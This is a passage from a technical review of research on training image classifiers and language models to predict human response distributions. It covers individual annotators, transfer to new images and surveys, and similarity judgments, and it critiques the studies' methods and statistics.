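| Accuracy, a model for each person | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Human-choice NLL, one model for the group | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Human-choice NLL, a model for each person | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

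A model of the group gets the same scores in every column. To tell the columns apart, researchers have to ask people again or predict each person separately. If $q_s$ is the response distribution of person *s* and $\bar q$ is the average over all *N* people, knowing who is answering can lower the NLL by at most

$$H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_s H(q_s)$$

This is never negative, and it is zero only when everyone has the same distribution.

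Asking someone the same question again requires no model, but people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Predicting their answers with a model avoids that problem. A failed prediction is hard to interpret, though, because the person may have been guessing or the model may not have learned their habits.

### From the group's model to one person's

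Wei and colleagues' digit experiment relied on prediction. They first fine-tuned a network on the group's answers to variMNIST, their set of generated ambiguous digits. They then copied this network for each of the 246 participants and trained each copy further on the 2:1:1 mix of that person's answers, the group's answers and MNIST. Each person had given about 475 usable answers, of which 80% (about 380) were for training.

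A person's 380 answers are far too few to learn to read digits from scratch. They are also few for learning that person's preferences, since ten digits form 45 pairs, which leaves about eight answers per pair. If someone reads 80% of the images between 4 and 9 as a 9, eight answers will fail to show a majority for 9 about 6% of the time. If they read 60% as a 9, this rises to 41%. The copy therefore starts with what people have in common and only has to learn how one person differs.

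Mixing in the group's answers also keeps the copy from fully matching the person. Where the network can't distinguish the person's images from the group's, the loss is lowest at the average of the two targets, with the person's target given twice the weight. If the group splits evenly between 4 and 9 and the person always says 9, the best output for 9 is (2 × 1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.83. If 70% of the group says 4 and the rest say 9, the person has to say 9 more than 60% of the time before the network's top choice changes to 9. This averaging keeps a few odd answers from having much effect.

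The individual networks were about 5 percentage points more accurate than the group network on people's held-out answers. Accuracy rose for 241 people and fell slightly for five. A person's held-out set has only about 95 answers, so a typical gain is about five more correct predictions. Of the five classifier types, the vision transformer and the multilayer perceptron gained most, and logistic regression gained least.

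Except for the logistic regression, the gains were mainly on images with high entropy. Where nearly everyone agrees, the group network already predicts each person correctly. If the whole gain came from the more disputed half of the images, the gain on those images would be about 10 points. On evenly split images, a perfect model would gain that much if half the people chose one answer 60% of the time and the other half chose the other answer 60% of the time. People like that would be much closer to answering at random than to always giving the same answer. People's true leanings could be stronger, since a network trained on 380 answers won't find all of them.

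Wei and colleagues write that each person's validation set did not overlap with the group's validation set. But the pooled data included everyone's answers, so any answer outside the group's validation set was in the group's training set. If this description is literally correct, the group network had already trained on the answers later used to test the individual networks. Both kinds of network would then look too accurate, and the measured difference between them could be too large or too small. Wei and colleagues may have meant something else, and their published code should make clear which data they used.

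The gains were smaller on other images. On the generated pictures of animals, fine-tuning on one person's answers added about 2 points, again by adjusting only the layer on top of CLIP. For faces, Deng and colleagues mixed one person's answers with the group's in a 2:1 ratio and left out the original face photographs. They report an average gain of 3 points for the 66 participants, but their figures for each classifier (2.5 points for CLIP, 3.5 for DAN and 1 for ResEmoNet) average 2.3. ResEmoNet gained the least from individual answers, although it had gained by far the most from the group's.

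### Eight clusters of participants

People who read ambiguous digits alike could share a model, so each would need to supply fewer answers. To look for such groups, Wei and colleagues used every participant's network to predict the answers to variMNIST, then used the results to calculate how similar the participants were. They found eight clusters. A participant's network predicted the answers of others in the same cluster better than those of people outside it.

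This last result is weak evidence that the clusters are real. The clusters consist of people whose networks behave alike, so the networks were bound to do better within them. A clustering method will also divide people into groups even when they vary smoothly, with no natural boundaries. A better test would form the clusters from half of each person's answers and check the predictions on the other half.

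*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) applies a similar idea to text, clustering annotators by how often they agree. Networks trained on all the clusters' labels together predicted those labels better than separate networks for each cluster or a single network trained on majority votes.

### Images made to divide two people

If individual networks have learned real differences between people, researchers should be able to generate an image that one particular person reads as a 3 and another as a 5. Wei and colleagues tried this in a laboratory with 18 new participants, whom they divided into six groups of three. They paired everyone within each group, which gave 18 pairs.

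In the first round, each participant classified 500 images from variMNIST, and the researchers trained a separate network on each participant's answers. For each pair of participants, they then used the controversial guidance from the first experiment to generate about 180 images that the two participants' networks should classify differently. Both participants classified these images in the second round.

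An image counted as a success if each person chose a different one of the two intended digits. The success rate was about 3 percentage points higher than for the first-round images. Cases in which both people chose the same intended digit rose by 1 point, and cases in which either chose any other digit fell by 4. Among the successes, the share in the intended direction rose by about 12 points, with increases for nearly all pairs.

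A modest difference between two people can produce this pattern. Suppose both always choose one of the two intended digits, and each chooses their own target with probability *a*. The share of successes and the share of those in the intended direction are

$$S = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad D = \frac{a^2}{S}$$

If *a* is 0.5, *S* and *D* are both 50%. If *a* is 0.56, *S* is only 51%, but *D* is 62%. If the first-round images had no systematic direction, a 12-point rise therefore corresponds to people choosing their own target about 56% of the time. This leaning is weak, but the networks learned it from 500 answers and it generalized to new images.

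The direction is also better evidence than the success rate. Images from networks that had learned from the group's answers might divide any two people more often, but the split should match the predicted direction only by chance. Showing each pair's images to the third member of their group, who was already in the laboratory, would have been informative.

### Perception or habit

A person who answers 9 more often than others do may see more nines, or may just press 9 when in doubt. The ten buttons stayed in the same positions throughout the digit experiment, so a preference for a digit would look the same as a preference for a place on the screen. Peterson and colleagues avoided this problem in CIFAR-10H by varying the order of the labels.

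The concentration of the gains on disputed images doesn't settle the question. Take the simplest possible model of a habit, which adds a fixed number to each digit's score for each person:

$$z_k^{(s)} = z_k + b_{s,k}$$

If the group network gives 4 and 9 a probability of 0.5 each, adding 1 to the score for 9 raises its probability to 0.73 and changes the prediction to 9. If the image is a clear 4 and the network gives 4 a probability of 0.99, the same addition lowers that probability only to 0.97, and the prediction is still 4. Even a habit of favoring one button regardless of the image would therefore show up mainly on ambiguous images.

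Several controls would help:

- Training a copy on another participant's answers instead of the person's own would show whether the gain is personal at all. Some of it may come simply from more training on ambiguous digits.
- Shuffling a person's answers among images made for the same pair of digits would keep their general preference for 9 over 4 but remove the connection to particular images. If the gain survived, the network would only have learned the preference.
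- Testing people again with the buttons rearranged would separate a preference for a digit from a preference for a position.

The first control alone can't distinguish perception from habit, because habits also vary from person to person. The cluster analysis comes close to providing the missing evidence. Wei and colleagues plot how well each network predicts the responses of its own participant, others in the same cluster and people outside it, but they don't report the differences numerically.

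If the paired images were balanced between directions, simple habits could not explain a rise of 12 points. Someone who favors 9 is easier to push towards 9 and harder to push towards 4, but with equal numbers of images in both directions, these effects would cancel. The rise would then have to come from how people read particular shapes. The researchers kept the images as balanced as possible, but images that suit both people's habits are probably easier to generate, so some imbalance may remain.

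### Four earlier answers

Hou trained three versions of a vision-language model to predict a person's next choice when shown distorted photographs in 16 classes. The first version received the person's last four images and answers as part of its input, the second received the same images with another person's answers, and the third received no earlier images or answers. Hou did not train a separate network for each person.

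| Earlier answers in the input | Human-choice NLL |
|---|---|
| The person's own | 1.467 |
| None | 1.477 |
| Another person's | 1.482 |

Giving the model the person's own earlier answers improved its predictions by 0.014 compared with giving it another person's, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.021. Both versions included the same earlier images, so the images can't explain the difference. The improvement is very small, raising the typical probability of the person's actual choice from 0.227 to 0.231. The advantage over no history was 0.010, with an interval that almost reaches zero, and none of the other measures showed a clear difference. The model also had to learn how to use the histories. In an earlier trial with one person, a model that had never trained with histories did much worse when it received them.

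Nobody saw the same image twice, so the test can't distinguish lasting preferences from temporary ones. Someone who has just answered "dog" three times may avoid saying it again, or may be getting tired. Four recent answers would reveal these temporary effects as well as they would reveal a stable habit.

### One network for many annotators

Text datasets often record who gave each label, and one network can then learn all the annotators at once. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave each annotator a separate output layer on top of a shared BERT model:

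$$p_s(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_s\, h(x) + b_s)$$

BERT turns the text *x* into a list of 768 numbers, $h(x)$, and the layer for annotator *s* turns these into probabilities for yes and no. The numbers in $b_s$ can represent the annotator's general tendency to say yes, and the weights $W_s$ let that tendency depend on the text. The loss sums the cross-entropies over the annotators who labelled each text, so everyone's answers train the shared BERT model, while each annotator's layer is trained only on their own.

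They argue that one person's labels are more consistent than majority votes. If different people label two posts that contain the same phrase, the majority may call one post hateful and the other not, even though each annotator would have judged both alike. A network trained on the votes then receives contradictory examples.

Davani and colleagues tested the method on hate speech and six emotions. It predicted the majority vote as well as or better than a network trained on that vote. This mainly shows that modelling individuals needn't reduce accuracy, since predicting the majority isn't the same as predicting individuals. Disagreement among the predicted annotators also tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of the network's uncertainty did. In the 2023 shared task on disagreement, *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) reports that a similar network failed to beat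 an ordinary BERT on the official score, which measured overall disagreement.

Each of these output layers has about 1,500 adjustable numbers. That is reasonable for the hate speech data, where 18 annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each, but not for someone who has labelled only 30 posts. An annotator embedding is a much shorter list of numbers that the network learns for each person and combines with its representation of the text, so people who answer alike can end up with similar lists.

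Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, also predicts individual annotators' answers, using both their identities and their demographic attributes. The user chooses what kinds of people sit on a "jury", and the jurors' predicted answers determine the output. According to *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), the full model did substantially better than one given only the attributes, but Gordon and colleagues didn't test one given only the identities.

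### Identity and demographics

Orlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 to predict how a particular person had rated a text. The five tasks covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of conversations with a chatbot. They compared four inputs: the text alone; the text with the person's age, gender, race and education; the text with an arbitrary identification number; and the text with all of these.

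On new texts judged by annotators who had appeared in training, the attributes helped a little and the number helped much more. Adding the attributes to the number made no substantial difference. For annotators who had not appeared in training, neither the attributes nor the number, alone or together, improved on using only the text. An unfamiliar number can't help, but the attributes should have helped if the model had learned how people of a certain age or education tend to judge texts.

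The attributes seem to have helped by identifying individual annotators. The gains were mostly for annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, and there was no consistent gain for those who shared their combination with many others. All the annotators lived in the United States, so differences between countries might still be useful to a model.

Other results are less clear. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which adding attributes to the text improved predictions, but adding identities made them worse than predictions from the text alone. They suggest that the datasets or the network design may be responsible.

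The 2025 shared task on disagreement also had a track for predicting individual annotators. For irony and NLI, the table gives the share of wrong predictions. For sarcasm and paraphrase, it gives the average distance between the predicted rating and the person's rating, as a fraction of the scale. The first four rows come from Leonardelli and colleagues. The other three come from *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, in which Sorensen and Choi (2025) tested variants of the winning system, Opt-ICL, after the shared task.

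| | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer for everyone | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| twinhter | 0.319 | 0.228 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| DeMeVa | 0.300 | 0.172 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| Opt-ICL | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Opt-ICL without demographics | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| Opt-ICL with one past answer | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| Opt-ICL without training on the dataset | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 | 0.257 |

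Predicting 506 people's judgements of irony was so hard that only Opt-ICL did significantly better than giving everyone the most frequent answer. Opt-ICL was wrong about 29% of the time, compared with 32% for the most frequent answer. The improvements were large on paraphrase and NLI, the two datasets with written explanations and only four annotators.

Demographics barely helped Opt-ICL. Leaving them out made a significant difference only for irony, where errors rose by 0.6 percentage points. Keeping only one past answer in the prompt raised those errors by 1.6 points, and on sarcasm it removed about a third of the system's advantage over always predicting the most frequent answer.

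For the paraphrase ratings, the distance nearly doubled when the prompt contained only one past answer, although the prompt still identified the annotator and the model had trained on 400 ratings from each one. Opt-ICL had trained on prompts full of past answers, so its training did little to encourage memorising individual annotators, and a prompt with one answer was unlike most of its training prompts. The test therefore probably exaggerates how much a differently trained model would need past answers, and it may not contradict Orlikowski and colleagues, who found that an identification number was enough.

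### How many answers each person must give

| Task | Answers per person | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | about 380 in training | 5 points over the group network |
| Faces | about 270 in training | 1 to 3.5 points over the group network |
| Distorted photographs | 4 in the input | NLL lower by 0.010 |
| Four of the five text-rating tasks | about 30 to 35 in training | clear gain over the text alone |
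| Sarcasm | about 29 in the prompt | distance of 0.156, compared with 0.185 for one answer |

About 30 answers can evidently be enough to improve predictions about a person if the model has learned the task from many other people. The table can't show how the benefit grows with more answers, because the tasks, models and measures all differ. Sorensen and Choi list this as a question for future work. Their prompts had room for only about 16 of each annotator's roughly 120 irony judgements, so the system might have done better with a longer prompt.

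Putting a person's past answers in the prompt has a practical advantage over using output layers or identification numbers, because a new person's answers can be added without further training. Whether this works as well for people who weren't in the training data is unknown, because the shared task didn't include any.

Answering 500 digit images takes perhaps ten minutes, since most of the participants' responses took between half a second and one and a half seconds, while reading 500 conversations would take days. But many of the answers in the digit experiment revealed little about the person, because nearly everyone agreed on about half of the images. Wei and colleagues propose using each person's network to generate the images that would best show how that person differs from others, and then training on the new answers. They expect this to greatly reduce the number of trials but haven't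 tried it.

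## Whether the match carries over to new images, observers and tasks

Nobody needs a classifier to predict responses that people have already given. Fine-tuning on human responses is useful only if the classifier can also predict responses to something new. Papers call success at this "generalization", but they use the word for several different findings:

| Finding | What researchers compare |
|---|---|
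| Accuracy on new images | The classifier's top class with the correct label |
| A match within one experiment | Its probabilities with people's responses to held-out images from the training experiment |
| A match in another experiment | Its probabilities with other people's responses to other images |
| A match on another task | Its answers to a different question with people's answers to that question |

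Training on CIFAR-10H helped networks recognise gazelles and zebras in photographs, but Peterson and colleagues had no human responses to those photographs, so the gain they measured was in accuracy, not in the match to human responses. For ambiguous digits and faces, the match was measured within one experiment.

Some papers also count a repeat of the whole procedure as generalization. Wei and colleagues do this with their natural-image experiment, but they generated new pictures, collected new responses and trained on them, so no network had to predict responses from an experiment it hadn't trained on. Singh and colleagues found that training on response distributions instead of hard labels lowered the KL divergence from people's answers by 32% on average. They tested this on two text datasets and on difficult CIFAR-10H photographs, training a separate model for each. Pavlovic and colleagues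 also trained separate networks on MNIST and on synthetic digits. People had labelled both collections in the same way, so running each network on the other collection would have been an easy test of transfer.

### From one set of distorted pictures to another

Hou ran a much stricter test with four vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. Two, Intern-Decision-4B and d1-3B, are "decision models", which their developers trained further to choose among fixed options. They are based on the other two, Qwen3.5-4B and LFM2.5-VL-3B respectively. Each model received a picture and a list of 16 classes, from airplane to truck, and gave a probability for each class.

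The training responses came from model-vs-human, a collection of 17 datasets with 84,523 human responses to 18,080 pictures, most of them distorted. Hou held out one dataset at a time (blurred photographs, photographs with random noise in every pixel, or sketches) and trained on the other 16. Where the collection identified the original photograph behind a held-out picture, Hou also removed other versions of that photograph from training. These tests were harder than a random split because the models had to predict responses to a kind of picture missing from their training data.

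The external test used ImageNet16H, the experiment in which Steyvers and colleagues had studied teams of people and machines. It uses 1,200 photographs, each at four levels of distortion, for a total of 4,800 images. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) describes the distortion as phase noise. Any photograph can be written as a sum of wave patterns, and phase noise shifts these waves at random so that they no longer line up to form clear edges. Hou excluded every photograph whose original had appeared in training or validation, which left about 3,000 images.

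Hou trained one version of each model on response distributions and another on correct hard labels, using the same images and the same weight for each. Four models, three held-out datasets and three random seeds gave 36 comparisons. Hou also fitted each version's temperature to human responses from the training experiment, so the versions trained on hard labels didn't do worse merely because they were overconfident. For two of the models, Hou also trained versions on class averages, on another model's output, and on responses shuffled among similar images.

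Each cell in the table lists how many comparisons of human-choice NLL were clearly better for the response distributions, showed no clear difference, or were clearly worse, in that order.

| Response distributions compared with | Source tests | ImageNet16H |
|---|---|---|
| Correct hard labels | 31 / 5 / 0 | 0 / 7 / 29 |
| Class averages | 17 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 18 |
| Another model's output | 18 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 / 14 |
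| Shuffled responses | 18 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 7 / 9 |
| OpenCLIP, not fine-tuned | 36 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 / 29 |

The responses to each individual picture helped on the source tests. When Hou showed the models a different picture of the same class with the same distortion, the advantage over hard labels shrank in all 36 comparisons. The result reversed on ImageNet16H. Even OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP, predicted people's responses better there, although only its temperature had been fitted to human responses. The comparisons share images and observers, so 29 out of 36 is much weaker evidence than 29 independent experiments would be.

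The most surprising result is how well training on class averages worked. On CIFAR-10H, it did nearly as well on new photographs as training on each image's response distribution, though the models there were tested against official labels. On ImageNet16H, it predicted human responses better in every comparison. This may be because the tendency to mistake bears for dogs is fairly general, while the particular bear images that fooled a few observers in one experiment are a poor guide to responses in the next.

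Fine-tuning on human responses could still be better than no fine-tuning. On ImageNet16H, Qwen improved on its original version in all nine comparisons and Intern-Decision in six, with no clear change in the other three. But LFM2.5 improved in only one and got worse in three, and d1 got worse in seven. Before fine-tuning, both decision models had predicted people's responses better than their counterparts. Fine-tuning reduced or reversed this advantage in 16 of 18 comparisons, so the model that matches people best at the start isn't necessarily the best one to fine-tune.

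The responses in ImageNet16H are not unusually hard to learn. In a further experiment, Hou trained the models on 960 of its 1,200 original images and tested them on another 120. This time, training on response distributions worked better than training on hard labels in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the other two showed no clear difference. In one run with Qwen, NLL was 1.17 before fine-tuning, 0.99 after training on hard labels and 0.90 after training on response distributions. Many of the same people responded to both the training and test images, so these results show a match only within one experiment.

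### How often people err and which mistakes they make

Splitting cross-entropy into a correctness term, for how often people are wrong, and an error-content term, for which wrong answers they give, helps explain the failure. On the source tests, training on response distributions improved the error-content term in all 36 comparisons. On ImageNet16H, it made the correctness term clearly worse in 32 of 36, while the error-content term was clearly better in five and showed no clear difference in the other 31. What the models had learned about how often people err made their predictions worse overall in the new experiment, but some of what they had learned about specific mistakes may have carried over.

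Hou also counted how often the model's top choice matched the person's answer on trials where the person was wrong. The table gives the gain from training on response distributions instead of hard labels, averaged over the four models.

| | Gain in matching people's wrong choices (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Source test, blurred photographs | 5.4 |
| Source test, pixel noise | 4.5 |
| Source test, sketches | 2.0 (no clear difference) |
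| ImageNet16H, after each of the three kinds of training | 2.2 to 2.7 |

All three gains on ImageNet16H are statistically clear. But this measure counts a correct answer as a failure to match, so a model can score higher by making more mistakes. Suppose people were wrong on 1,000 trials, and a model trained on hard labels is also wrong on 500 of them. If it gives the person's wrong answer on 30% of those 500, it matches 150 responses. A model that is wrong on 580 of the trials and matches at the same 30% rate matches 174, a gain of 2.4 percentage points, though it is no better at predicting which mistakes people make.

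This could be part of the explanation, since training on response distributions often reduced accuracy on the source tests. The error-content term avoids this problem because it rescales the probabilities of the wrong classes to add up to one. Its external result is correspondingly weaker, and also depends on how the stopping point for hard-label training is chosen. When Hou chose it by the model's fit to correct labels instead of human responses, the number of clearly favorable comparisons rose from five to 16.

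The correctness term may have got worse because people were right about 78% of the time on ImageNet16H but only 63% to 65% of the time in the training data. A model fitted to the higher error rate will give the wrong classes too much probability. If it gives the correct class 0.65 on a photograph that 78% of people get right, the correctness term is 0.57, compared with a minimum of 0.53. However, the versions trained on hard labels had temperatures fitted to the same error-prone responses, so they should have had a similar problem.

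Adjusting the models to the new error rate didn't change the outcome either. Hou used 20% of the ImageNet16H originals to fit a correction for each model and tested it on the rest:

$$p' = \mathrm{softmax}(\alpha \log p + b)$$

Here $\alpha$ makes all predictions more or less confident, and $b$ adjusts each class separately, for example by making "dog" generally more likely. Using both adjustments improved every model, but the versions trained on response distributions were still clearly worse than those trained on hard labels in 35 of 36 comparisons. With $\alpha$ alone, they were worse in all 36.

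The same correction applies to every photograph, so it can't fix a model that wrongly predicts which ones people find hard. Such errors probably cause much of the remaining problem. On photographs that all observers had recognised, the versions trained on response distributions were clearly worse in 23 comparisons and better in three. On photographs that all observers had got wrong, no comparison showed a clear difference, although these versions had the lower NLL in 31. Perhaps the models had learned which signs of blur or pixel noise make an object hard to recognise, and those signs were misleading for phase noise.

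### Too many changes at once

The images, the observers and the procedure all changed between model-vs-human and ImageNet16H. If the new observers were more careful, or the new procedure made the task easier, people would make fewer errors even on the same photographs. The model could then have judged the images correctly and still failed to predict the responses. Hou's design can't separate the effects of these three changes.

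Showing some of the old images to new observers under both the old and new procedures would help explain why a model fails to predict new responses. If the model predicted the new observers' responses well under the old procedure but not the new one, the change in procedure would be responsible. If it failed under both, a difference between the groups of observers would be the more likely cause. If it failed only on the new images, that would point to the images as the cause.

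The amount of training doesn't seem to explain the weak transfer. Hou compared training on response distributions with training on hard labels for Qwen and Intern-Decision, after three and ten passes through the data. Response distributions did better on the source test in all 12 comparisons, but never clearly better on ImageNet16H. Training the part of the model that processes images, which Hou had otherwise kept fixed, made external results clearly worse in five of eight cases and didn't clearly improve any. All these experiments used one 16-class recognition task and models with three or four billion parameters, so larger models might transfer better.

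### Predicting whether a tower will fall

Human judgments about simulated towers transferred much better to photographs. The basic task in *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) was to say whether a tower of colored blocks would fall. A physics simulator generated the towers and supplied the correct answers. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 images of towers with two to four blocks.

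One version of the model was trained on the correct answers and another on human answers. About 100 people gave the human answers, each judging different towers, so each image had only one answer. Only 63.5% of these answers were correct, but training on them still considerably improved the model's predictions of which towers would really fall, including towers with more blocks than it had seen in training. Many of the mistakes presumably cancelled out across similar towers.

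Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested both versions against three other groups of about 100 people. One group judged 120 new simulated towers, another judged photographs of 100 real towers, and the last judged whether any other block in each of 80 simulated pyramids would fall if the red one weren't there. The table gives the average kappa between the model and individual people, which is the same as error consistency here because there are only two possible answers.

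| Trained on | Simulated towers | Photographs of real towers | Pyramids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Human answers | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.01 |

Almost all the agreement with people carried over to the photographs, even though the images and most likely the observers were new. The confidence intervals for these values come from resampling model-person pairs and don't account for having only 100 photographs. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, although the difference between 0.31 and 0.10 is also large.

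The version trained on correct answers performed above chance only on photographs of towers with four blocks, so its low kappa on the photographs may partly reflect difficulty interpreting the images. One possible explanation, which Schulze Buschoff and colleagues didn't test, is that the correct answers often depend on small offsets, which the model learned to detect from details of the simulated images. People may rely on more obvious features that are also visible in a photograph, such as how far a tower leans.

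These results don't contradict Hou's. Kappa compares only yes-or-no answers and adjusts for each judge's accuracy. A model can therefore overestimate how often people err without lowering its kappa much, whereas NLL penalises this directly. A yes-or-no task also can't test whether a model predicts which of several wrong answers people choose.

On the pyramids, the agreement disappeared (kappa −0.01). The pyramid task requires judging whether a structure would be stable without one block, so skill at judging towers ought to help, but it didn't, even after training on correct answers. Models trained on pyramids also failed to judge towers. Models trained on both learned both tasks, so their size wasn't the obstacle. A model that can't do a task is unlikely to make human-like mistakes on it, so the kappa mainly shows that the skill didn't transfer. We can't tell from it whether human-like judgment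 would have transferred with the skill.

### Training on similarity instead of classes

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, trained vision models on human judgments of similarity. People saw three pictures and picked the odd one out, which amounts to choosing the two that are most alike. A vision model represents each picture as a list of numbers, and the similarity $S_{ij}$ between pictures *i* and *j* comes from multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the results. The softmax function turns the three similarities into probabilities:

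$$P(i,j \text{ most alike}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

If the similarity between a dog and a wolf is 2, and the similarity between each of them and a fish is 0.5, the fish is the odd one out with probability 0.69. Researchers can train these probabilities to match human response distributions, just as they can with class probabilities.

Muttenthaler and colleagues had far too few human judgments to cover a large image collection, so they worked in two steps. They first adapted a large vision model, the "teacher", to judgments about 1,854 objects, using soft labels that a statistical model had estimated from people's choices. They trained only a transformation of the teacher's existing representations, with a penalty for distorting them too much. The teacher picked the same odd one out as people 61.7% of the time, compared with a maximum of 66.7% given how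 consistent people's choices were. It then supplied soft labels for triplets of ImageNet photographs, which Muttenthaler and colleagues used to fine-tune several other vision models.

The researchers collected new judgments from 473 people to test the models. The table shows how often the models agreed with the majority; guessing would agree 33% of the time.

| Triplets | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | One person with the majority of the others |
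|---|---|---|---|
| Three very different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three things of the same kind | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |

On triplets of very different things, the fine-tuned models agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. This is possible because a model that has learned the common responses doesn't have any one person's peculiarities. On triplets with two pictures from one category and one from another, several models were already close to human agreement before fine-tuning.

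Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether the models were uncertain about the same triplets as people. They assumed that people take longer to respond when they are less sure, and compared response times with the entropy of the model's three probabilities. For triplets of very different things, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before fine-tuning and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards, even though the models hadn't been trained on response times. This shows that the models tended to be less certain about the triplets that took people longer, but not that their probabilities matched how often people chose each picture.

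The match also extended to other ways of asking about similarity, such as rating pairs of pictures on a scale or arranging many pictures by similarity. On the arrangement task, the correlation with people's judgments rose to as much as 14 times its original value. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the original value in that case was at most about 0.07, which makes the increase less impressive than it sounds. The new experiments are better evidence of transfer than a held-out test because they used different people, pictures and instructions. But the change of task was modest, since all the tasks asked about similarity.

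To check that the human judgments mattered, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared one of their models with a similar model that hadn't been aligned with people. They asked people about triplets for which the two models gave different answers. Every participant chose the aligned model's answer more often than the other model's.

With only one labelled example per class, fine-tuning on similarity also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that people recognise but networks often get wrong. These gains in accuracy on new images don't show whether the models would choose "dog" for a distorted bear as often as people do.

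Similarity judgments may transfer better than class choices because they cover relations among many kinds of objects, while Hou's models chose from only 16 classes. The pictures in the similarity study were also mostly clear, so its models didn't have to learn how a particular distortion affects people. But the two studies also differ in models, training and measures, and nobody has compared the two kinds of judgment under the same conditions.

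### Other texts and other annotators

Early transfer tests with text measured accuracy. Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, trained RoBERTa on crowd labels from one source and tested it on another for four tasks. On sentence pairs and on medical sentences, where there were fewer than 1,000 training examples, soft labels worked better than the experts' hard labels. Hard labels worked best for identifying parts of speech, where the models were trained on tweets and tested on newspaper articles. They suggest that the hard labels had an advantage because a program trained on newspaper text had produced the first draft of those labels.

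In the fourth task, detecting toxic comments, the training and test labels came from different annotators. The crowd labels used for training came from people chosen partly for their membership of particular groups, while the test labels came from an earlier and more general pool. Training on the new annotators' majority votes gave an F1 score almost 20 points lower than training on the original labels. Training on simple response shares also did badly, but labels from Dawid and Skene's method, and from another statistical model that estimates each annotator's reliability, did much better.

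No single way of making soft labels was best on all four tasks. Combining several was more dependable, though not always best. All the scores compare predictions with one official label per example, so they don't measure whether the models matched the distribution of answers in the new setting. On the toxicity task, a low score might even mean that a model had learned the new annotators' views correctly.

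### From one survey to another

Opinion surveys now provide some of the best evidence that response distributions can transfer. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict how particular groups of Americans would answer multiple-choice questions. The training data contained 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center, with a response distribution for each group, such as people living in the South. They then tested the models on Pew surveys held out of training and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

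The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, with lower values being better.

| | Other Pew surveys | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt, no fine-tuning | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of the same people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

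Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32% on the other Pew surveys and by 40% on the General Social Survey, so the improvement was no smaller when a different organisation ran the survey. The three smaller models that Suh and colleagues tested also improved on both. The questions and respondents were new, but both organisations ask the US population similar kinds of questions, so the results don't show how well the models would predict answers in another country.

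Suh and colleagues compared fine-tuning with various prompts and a method that combines several language models, but not with temperature scaling. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, made that comparison using 1,506 Pew questions and a model with only 1 billion parameters. The average distance from the human response distributions was 0.22 originally, 0.17 with a single temperature and 0.13 on held-out questions after fine-tuning. Softening all the predictions with one temperature therefore achieved over half of the improvement.

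Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion or the environment, and tested it on seven others. The match improved for all but one combination of topics. It improved most when the model was trained on COVID-19 or politics and tested on trust in institutions, and when it was trained on attitudes towards technology companies and tested on online dating and social media. Some of the improvement on every topic probably came from softening, because Jo compared these models with the original one at its normal temperature. But softening alone wouldn't explain why related topics gained most.

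Social science experiments are a harder test, because some are designed to test the effect of a small change in wording. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from 210 such experiments with 400,491 participants. The models predicted each person's answer from their age, income and other characteristics, and from what they had read in the experiment. The table shows how much fine-tuning improved the models' match with response distributions.

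| What was new in the test | Improvement |
|---|---|
| The whole study | 26% |
| The question, in a study used for training | 49% |
| The experimental condition, in a study used for training | 71% |

When the model had already trained on part of the study, the improvement was nearly twice as large for new questions and nearly three times as large for new conditions. Researchers who test a model only on new conditions or questions from studies it has partly trained on would therefore greatly overestimate how well it predicts a new experiment. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the best response distributions, while training the model to prefer a person's actual answer over someone else's gave the best predictions for individuals.

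The broadest attempt so far is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues made by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter language model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), it predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models and generalised to tasks outside its training data. The same paper reports that another system, in which a language model writes small psychological models as computer code, matched or exceeded Centaur without any fine-tuning.

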